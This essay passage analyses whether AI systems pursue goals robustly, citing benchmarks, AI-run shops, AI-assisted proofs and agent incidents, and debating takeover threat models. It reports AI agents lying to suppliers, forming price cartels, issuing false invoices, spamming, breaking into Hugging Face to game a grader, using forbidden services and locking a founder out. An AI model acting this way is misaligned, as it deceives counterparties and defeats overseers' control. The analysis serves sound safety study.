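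Longer programmes have more obstacles, so a system that completes them must be better at returning to its aim after a setback. Only unforeseen obstacles require this ability. If a programme has 40 obstacles and existing procedures deal with 36 of them, the system needs an 84% success rate at each of the other four to have about a 50% chance of completing the programme. People can reduce that number further by handling some of the four themselves.

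This supports Soares's claim that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things in his sense, and suggests that the link strengthens as tasks get longer and less familiar. But the required success rate rises smoothly, and no row of the table marks the point where a tool becomes an agent. Grace makes a similar complaint about the wider case for AI risk. There is some pressure toward goal-directedness, and some amount of goal-directedness would be disastrous, but nobody has measured either. Without those measurements, the drug company can't use the argument to decide whether a nine-month programme is already too long to hand over.

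## What tests and incidents show about goal pursuit in capable systems

Nobody can say how much goal-directedness a nine-month drug programme needs, but researchers can give an AI agent a goal and watch what it does when things go wrong. The longest tests put agents in charge of small businesses. A shop is a good test because the goal is simple and setbacks are frequent, including some caused by people who want the agent's money.

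### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute worse goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. If the model can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs scores the model only on its final bank balance.

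Models had already beaten the human baseline of $844 on the first, simpler version of the test in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The version 2 scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, rounded |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
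| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

By September 2026 the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. The top models used their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and showed no sign of getting worse. The best models can hold to a goal for a year, at least in this simulation.

They also found ways to avoid paying suppliers' higher prices. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these lower amounts. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, so success in this test doesn't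 require lying.

How far a model will go for a goal can also change between versions. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Cartels among AI models are not very dependable. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

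Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Epoch Capabilities Index but came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, which earned no bulk discount, and haggled weakly. Its suspicion was partly right, since the published description warns that suppliers cheat and go bankrupt.

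This makes the low score hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve using all its skills, and nobody knows how much Fable 5.2 could achieve. It may run a vending machine badly because of its weak memory, or it may run one well when it believes the money is real.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge of snacks and drinks in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the trial was the first phase of an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic called it a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

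The shop did badly. As Toner recounts, someone offered $100 for a set of drinks that cost $15, and the model said only that it would consider the offer. It sometimes made up the address for payments, so the money couldn't arrive. It sold metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

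According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents in real businesses had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and handled small jobs, but they planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The agents still showed poor judgement. Both favoured a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until a person pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

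By June 2026 the vending machine in Anthropic's office was running so smoothly that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company built the system, and Anthropic's staff are unusually friendly customers. Still, an AI agent seems able to run a vending business well if it has good tools and has been corrected for a year.

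A café is harder for an AI to run. Mona, the AI manager of a café in Stockholm, had a strong start, but the café had made no profit after five months, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Over the summer, Mona responded to staff throwing away unsold pastries by ordering no more fresh food and keeping only one item, a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time at room temperature. This eliminated the waste, but office workers and families who came in at lunchtime found nothing to eat and left, some promising never to return. Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty in November.

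*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs tested three of the newest models with real money in late November 2026. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and email, and no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. The figures are totals of the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

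| Model | Sales at its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The winner sold nothing and would have lost to a business that did nothing, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model pursued the goal best. Few people could open five shops and make a profit in just over three days either. Claude's 11 sales, at businesses such as Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, may be more impressive than the winner's result.

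An earlier trial with looser rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to spend most of the time idle, and one of them, Muse, slept for over 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.)

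After meeting an obstacle, Qwen turned to invoices as a new way to reach the same goal, which is the behaviour Soares expects from systems able to complete long tasks. The invoices were useless because hardly anyone pays a bill for something they never received, so an agent can be persistent and still pursue its goal very badly.

### Drift, and two kinds of error

A shop's balance doesn't show whether the agent kept its goal but chose bad methods or lost track of the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal in a simulated trading job, then exposing them to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest version of the test.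 As the record got longer, agents became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

Those models are now old, and newer tests run much longer. A run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, at least 600 times as many. The newer tests measure goal drift less carefully, but a model that had stopped trying to make money would be unlikely to finish with $15,000.

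*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model's errors are consistent or scattered. One of the researchers is Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 comparison suggested that smarter things tend to be less coherent. The newer study gives a model the same task many times and splits its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The study defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

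Suppose a café should order 100 pastries a day. One manager always orders 60, so the bias is −40, the variance is zero, and the mean squared error is 1,600. Another manager orders 60 on half of the days and 140 on the rest, at random. The average order is right, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 1,600 and the error is the same as the first manager's. Incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0 for the first manager and 1 for the second. The first manager looks like someone with the wrong goal, and the second looks like someone with no fixed goal.

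Hägele and colleagues tested some of the best models of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming and other tasks. In every test, the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some settings and less so in others. The researchers expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

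This is some evidence against Soares's picture, in which long tasks require coherence, but an agent can vary between runs and still have a firm goal within each one. An agent that cheats suppliers in one run and forms a cartel in the next may be pursuing profit single-mindedly both times. Incoherence is also measured as a share of errors, so it can rise while the total number of errors falls.

Real failures include both kinds. Mona's failure was consistent, with the display case empty day after day. ShellBench, a November 2026 test of everyday chores, found a mixture. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked through emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which were out of date or fraudulent. GPT-6 Astra did best, but across three identical runs, it completed fewer than half of the tasks every time they were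 tried. In one task, the agents overlooked a child who needed collecting from school in 79.5% of cases, which is too often to be chance. About 10% of attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.

### What systems of the same generation build

In 2026, coding agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the agents ported nearly 49,000 lines a day. A port is easier to check than most work of this size because the new program should do what the old one did, but a few years earlier this port would have taken a team of programmers a long time.

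In July 2026, Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1884 about when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on X and thanked the model. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified the result.

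Claude also produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. According to Anthropic, Claude did this in 11 days, "working largely autonomously". In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

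On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his four-page statement. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar claim in a simpler branch of mathematics, but that proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge's idea was to replace this technique with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many the proof needed. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

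He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their full confidence.

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
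3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly the one in Mathlib and not an easier claim that resembles it.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 files pass and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a wider version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every generalisation mathematicians have proposed. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, Zvi reports.

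The proof could be wrong only through a very odd coincidence of bugs. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and its president says they date from "a pre-AI era".

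The certificate covers the mathematics but not how much of it Claude contributed. The evidence for Claude's share is mainly the word of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was generous about his collaborator. Credit is a contentious subject in this field. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related equations with Alpöge, raised doubts about where the proof came from.

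### The 2021 question about mathematics

In 2021 Ngo hoped for an AI that could be far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. In a later list of tasks, he put the Riemann hypothesis just before founding a billion-dollar company.

Events have followed the order of his list so far. Within about two weeks, one version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and another lost money at five tiny businesses. This would be very surprising if gains in mathematical ability brought gains in business sense at anything like the same rate. It therefore counts against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's red-car argument, that anything good enough at hard intellectual work is also good at getting its way in the world.

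But Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might do advanced mathematics safely, and he worried more about science. The 2026 results therefore do little to settle his argument with Ngo.

People also supplied a lot of the direction. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and decided what to do with the result. The Fermat proof is a better test of persistence because Claude worked on it for 11 days with little help. A project that long runs into many dead ends, and the agent has to return to the theorem after each one. But the obstacles were all mathematical, and nobody tried to cheat Claude or told it to stop.

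An episode from August 2026 suggests how a capable system may behave when its goal is out of reach. According to Anthropic, someone at the company asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a smaller new result along the way, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is a desirable way for a tool to fail, but it is a single case, and the company that sells the model chose to publish it.

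The larger difficulty is that Claude is a general model, not the specialised theorem prover Ngo described. Its developers also train it to write software, operate computers and carry out long jobs. This gives it plenty of practice at acting in the world, so its excellent mathematics can't show that an AI could do mathematics without such practice.

### Agents that pursued ends nobody had approved

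In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

An independent investigation published by METR on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program that marked the test worked, more than to steal the answers.

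The agents broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test, and there is no sign that they planned to gain power or to escape for its own sake. This is close to what Soares predicted, since the agents found a new way to reach their assigned goal by attacking a target outside the assignment. The incident also answers a doubt about AISI's simulated attacks, which had no defenders, because Hugging Face was a real company with real security.

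The shared board also allows a goal to outlast every agent working on it, if each new agent reads what the others wrote. One agent may lose track of what it was doing after a few hours, but the record of 70,000 messages remains. This is a problem for a drug company that hopes to keep control by giving every job to a fresh copy of the AI, because the copies may find a way to tell each other what the programme is for.

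About 500 agents did not join. They may have had other work, missed the relevant messages, or declined. If they were copies of the same model with the same instructions, the difference suggests that some runs ended up attacking without the model having a fixed aim to attack. This would fit the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured, although 700 agents working together for three days is not scattered behaviour in the ordinary sense.

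Other incidents in 2026 were smaller:

- Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. If the mistake made real companies look like practice targets, this is more a failure of the testers than of the models.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot that it had no permission to use. OpenAI stopped the run, and soon paused other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.
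- In November an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra took over a small company's group of AI agents, froze the lead agent and locked one of the founders out of his main way of directing them. Zvi passes on the account of the other founder, Sy Campos. The trouble began when the first founder asked about an old security flaw and the content filters stopped the lead agent from working.

In a full simulation run by AISI, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. These rates count only completed attacks, so the higher rate for Astra, the newer model, could reflect a greater tendency to attack, or only a greater ability to succeed when it tried.

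### Persistence before judgement

Agents did poorly at running shops, yet in the break-in they organised 700 agents against a technology company. The causes of jaggedness explain most of this difference. An attacker gets quick feedback, while a café manager finds out months later, if at all, that a decision was wrong.

In both cases, the agents also pursued something easy to measure well past the point where a sensible employee would have stopped, and did not seem to consider what the person who set the task would want. Mona reduced waste to zero and drove away the customers. The agents in OpenAI's test targeted the marking program and broke into a company. Zvi reaches a similar verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*, finding it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

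This evidence suggests that robust goal pursuit involves at least two abilities that arrive at different times. The best models can already persist within a task, for days in real systems and for a year in simulation, but they don't yet have dependable judgement about how to pursue the goal and when to stop. Tool building came before both in the sense that matters to Ngo, since AI wrote excellent software and proofs while the shops it ran were still losing money. But the gap between useful tools and agents that work around people's wishes was short and may not have existed, since the Jacobian counterexample and the Hugging Face attack happened within ten days of each other.

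An AI that lacks the judgement to run a café probably can't carry out a takeover for now. Its poor judgement is less reassuring about accidents, because an AI needs only persistence and access to cause one.

None of this shows that a model has a goal of its own that it carries from one task to the next. The agents at Hugging Face wanted, in Soares's behavioural sense, to do well on the test they were given. Nobody has reported that the same model pursued that aim in its next assignment, or that Opus 5 looked for cartels when it was writing code. The kind of takeover Yudkowsky fears would need a goal that lasts beyond the task. The tests above mostly couldn't detect such a goal, since each gives the agent a goal and ends when the task does.

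The results also don't show how a system trained only as a tool would behave. General models wrote the proofs, ran the shops and carried out the attacks, after training that mixed all of this work. Their persistence may come from practice at long jobs, in which case a pure theorem prover might have little of it, as Ngo hoped. Or returning to the same theorem for 11 days may itself teach an AI not to give up when a person is in the way. AlphaFold 2 can't settle this, because it stops once it has predicted a protein's shape and so never needed to persist.

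## How the gap between tools and goals affects the timing of risk

AI could become good at building tools before it can pursue goals robustly, afterward, or at about the same time. If tools come first, people can misuse AI before AI can act against them, but they can also use it to prepare. If goal pursuit comes first, early agents will be persistent but not very capable, and most of their attempts to get around people will fail visibly. If the two arrive together, people will have little warning and little time to prepare.

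By late 2026, AI could write excellent software and proofs but couldn't run a café. This pattern looks like the first order. However, AI's persistence had also led it to attack a real company, which looks more like the second.

### Misuse before takeover

An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs an AI that is very good at biology, even if it can't run a shop. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* uses this case to argue that the first harms to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. That is a reasonable expectation as long as AI abilities stay uneven. A takeover probably needs many abilities, so it can't happen until AI has the last of them, while misuse may need only one ability from the AI because a person supplies the others.

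The person may not manage this, though. In 2025 the best models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could make a beginner competent at hands-on laboratory work.

They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to choose the right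 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether participants finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

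The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and such progress can come well before more people finish the tasks.

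The trial is a poor guide to late 2026 because it used models from mid-2025. Many participants also made limited use of them; 40% of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image. A more practised user with a newer model might do much better. But the results are still a good reason not to assume that harm begins as soon as a useful tool arrives. The delay depends on the field. Biology takes equipment, manual skill and days of waiting for cells to grow, whereas a hacking program can run as soon as a model finishes writing it. Misuse should therefore follow the tool much sooner in hacking than in biology.

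### An interval for making AI safer

People can also use the interval to prepare for more dangerous systems. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this project "AI for AI safety". Participants in the debate call the interval a sweet spot because AI can already do much safety work but cannot yet escape human control.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. If only the first loop runs, safety depends on human researchers, who are too few and too slow to keep up. He therefore sets the milestone of an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it would supply far more researchers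 for the remaining work.

He also argues that an AI able to escape human control would very likely be able to do expert alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. He concludes that somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research for at least a while before anyone loses control.

This argument doesn't establish how long the interval will be, and it concerns only the AI's capabilities. An AI with hostile aims might sabotage its research or pretend to be bad at it. Even an AI without such aims might produce flawed work that looks good to its examiners, because alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback and little agreement about which research is good.

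In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Rogero (2025) argues that the interval is unlikely to exist, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment will probably be clever enough to wonder why it should. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that he is picturing an AI that knows it has bad aims, and he thinks people can still get useful work out of it.

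Ryan Greenblatt conceded more, agreeing that AI better than the top experts in most digital research could probably take over the world if people deployed it widely and trusted it for several years without strong precautions. But he thinks it may be much easier to align AI that is only just good enough to take humans' place in safety research than to align something vastly superhuman. Weaker systems can help with the first task by adding labour.

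People also disagree about whether more labour is what alignment needs. Simon Lermen, another participant, compared alignment to an excavation in which enough shovelling will finish the job if there is only sand, but no amount of ordinary labour will get through bedrock. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between kinds of research. He is fairly optimistic about experiments, which look like normal science, and less optimistic about conceptual questions, where the main way to check an answer is for people to think hard about it.

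Rogero's case is strongest against the hope that one AI will solve the whole problem. It is weaker against using AI for smaller jobs that people can check as they go, such as running thousands of experiments on how to detect deception. The interval could therefore exist for only some safety work.

### Failed attempts as warnings

If goal pursuit comes first, people learn about the danger from failed attempts. How many failures they see depends on how likely success must be before an AI tries. An AI that acts when its chance of success is 10% will fail nine times in ten, while one that waits until its chance is 95% will fail only one time in 20.

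A participant in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggested that an AI might see a 10% chance as its best and act on it rather than wait, because it expects more powerful systems to come along later.

Warnings help only if people address the cause of the bad behaviour. Another participant cautioned against simply driving the rate of such behaviour in tests to zero, because a falling rate will look like progress even if the cause remains. For example, training an agent to stop attacking the programs that mark its tests might teach it to respect limits, or only to leave marking programs alone.

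### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less warning. In a passage quoted in Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the future into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill us, "because it would succeed". Engineers have to develop safety methods in the first period that still work in the second, when one failure is fatal. The problem is worst if AI becomes useful as a tool and starts pursuing goals at the same time, since any AI capable enough to help much would then already belong to the second period.

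The book's online supplement compares this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator of your country by first making him the pretend dictator of your town. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still beat him up. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he had no way to do during the test.

A critic in the online discussion, who works on alignment, objected that there will be a series of Bobs rather than one, because each AI model will be more capable than the last and trusted with more. It is as if Bob started as an intern, then managed a team, and later ran a real town and a province. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The critic instead expects failures that grow in size. If it all ends badly,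 the critic thinks, it will be because people had many chances to get it right and failed each time.

Suppose that a hostile aim has a 70% chance of staying hidden in each generation of models. It will stay hidden through five generations with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

This supports the critic only if each generation gives an independent chance to catch the problem. If all the tests miss the same things, testing five generations may be little better than testing one.

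Defenders of the division accept that people will learn from earlier failures, but argue that even a much improved monitoring method can't be tried on an AI capable of taking over until such an AI exists. An earlier model may have passed every test because it had no reason to think about taking over while it couldn't win. Another critic replied that new conditions don't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic who works on alignment also doubts that takeover is a single ability. AI will probably become skilled at hacking and at biology at different times, and a tendency to act in secret should show up in smaller ways first.

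Everyone in this exchange can agree that if AI gets far enough, there will be a first AI able to take over. They disagree about how much it will resemble the last one that couldn't. Gradual progress helps by making the two similar in ability, so a safety method is less likely to work one month and fail completely the next. It doesn't guarantee that they'll behave alike, because only the later one has the option of taking over. Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open what happens before the first superhuman system, which seems right.

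### A rough model of the interval

We can estimate the length of the interval from three numbers:

months = doublings between the two thresholds × months per doubling / research speed-up

A doubling here means a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose that a tool is useful if it works half the time, because its user can throw away the failures. Robust goal pursuit might have to work 80% or 99% of the time on equally long tasks, because people may stop an AI after one failed attempt. With the slope that METR's data give for Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling every four months, the intervals are as follows:

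| Success rate that goal pursuit needs | Doublings | Months at the current pace | Months with a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 22 | 11 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 45 | 23 |

The bottom row comes from extending the curve far beyond its data. Taken literally, it means that Opus 4.5 reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. Even the top row depends on a slope that is probably too gentle, so the real interval could be shorter.

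The interval also depends on the tasks. If goal pursuit also requires tasks eight times as long, that adds three doublings, or a year, to the interval. If people can check a tool's results so easily that it is useful at a 20% success rate, the tool arrives 3.4 doublings earlier, and the interval grows by 14 months.

More importantly, the model assumes that building tools and pursuing goals take the same ability at two levels of reliability. If pursuing goals is partly a separate skill, as the poor judgement of AI shopkeepers suggests, it could arrive years later than the table implies, or before the tool does. The model is therefore most useful for seeing how a change such as faster research would affect the interval.

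### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed claims. In a survey for the report on Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

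Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who collect these figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which were also self-reported. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but heavier use is only indirect evidence of how much the models help. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported productivity gains hard to interpret, but they consider the upward trend clear.

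When AI makes people more productive, research speeds up by less, because it also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for people's work and five for experiments to run. If AI makes the people four times as fast, the project takes 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 weeks, an overall speed-up of 1.6 times. That would cut the 14-month interval to under nine months. Even this overstates the effect, because METR's four-month doubling time already includes whatever help AI was giving when METR measured it, so only speed-up beyond that would shorten the interval.

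### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their model traces an improvement through a feedback loop.

1. *A better model makes research more productive.* This is the step they know least about.
2. *More research makes algorithms more efficient*, so that developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. By their rough estimate, research effort and efficiency have each been tripling every year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency.
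3. *More efficient algorithms make a better model.* An extra 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

For a gain of one point to produce at least one more point, it must raise research productivity by about

1 / 0.065 ≈ 15%

To estimate the actual rate, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no help and that Anthropic's fourfold figure for 2026 is correct. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. If the gain was only twofold, each point added about 4%.

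Below the threshold, the loop still speeds up progress, but each round adds less than the one before. At 9%, a one-point gain from a new data centre would grow to a little over two points and then stop.

The 9% is an average, so recent points may have added more. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

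### How useful tools shorten the interval

Much of AI development is tool building, such as writing code, running experiments and improving algorithms. The ability that starts the interval therefore also helps to shorten it. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 14-month interval shrinks only to about 12 months, but the 45-month interval shrinks to about 28. This kind of acceleration is therefore most serious for people who are counting on a long interval.

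Several things could slow the loop down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) highlights the delay between an improvement and when it makes research more productive. If developers need six months to train a model, test it and put it to work on the next one, only two rounds fit into 14 months, while seven fit into 45. The paper's model also allows for improvements getting harder to find as ability rises.

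The speed-up may also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Similarly, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can't get more than twice as fast on that chip.

If AI progress sped up only in some areas, the order in which capabilities arrive would change, as well as the speed. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will improve fastest at work that a program can check, such as mathematics and software, and more slowly at work that takes taste or vision. If robust goal pursuit depends on that second kind of work, faster research would bring better tools without bringing goal pursuit any closer, and it would be a mistake to divide the whole expected wait by the speed-up.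 But narrow progress could also help with goal pursuit. An AI that is only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn on the job, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of AI shopkeepers.

The length of the interval matters less than how much safety work people and AI do in it. If AI doubles the pace of development but doesn't speed up safety research, the 14-month interval shrinks to seven months, with time for seven months of safety work at today's pace. If AI also doubles the pace of safety research, there is time for 14 months' worth of work. If it makes safety research four times as fast, there is time for about 27.

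Carlsmith's second feedback loop therefore has to run at least as fast as the first. That will be difficult where safety research is harder to check than a benchmark score. He suggests starting with experiments, which AI can help with soonest, and using them to find better ways of checking the rest of the research. Some preparations hardly speed up at all. A law that takes 18 months to pass will come too late for a 14-month interval, however fast the research goes.

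### What would make the interval longer

Developers can slow down, but the timing matters. A six-month pause after AI becomes useful for safety work and before it can pursue goals robustly adds six months to the interval. The same pause a year earlier would delay both thresholds and leave the interval as it was. (It would still give human researchers six more months.)

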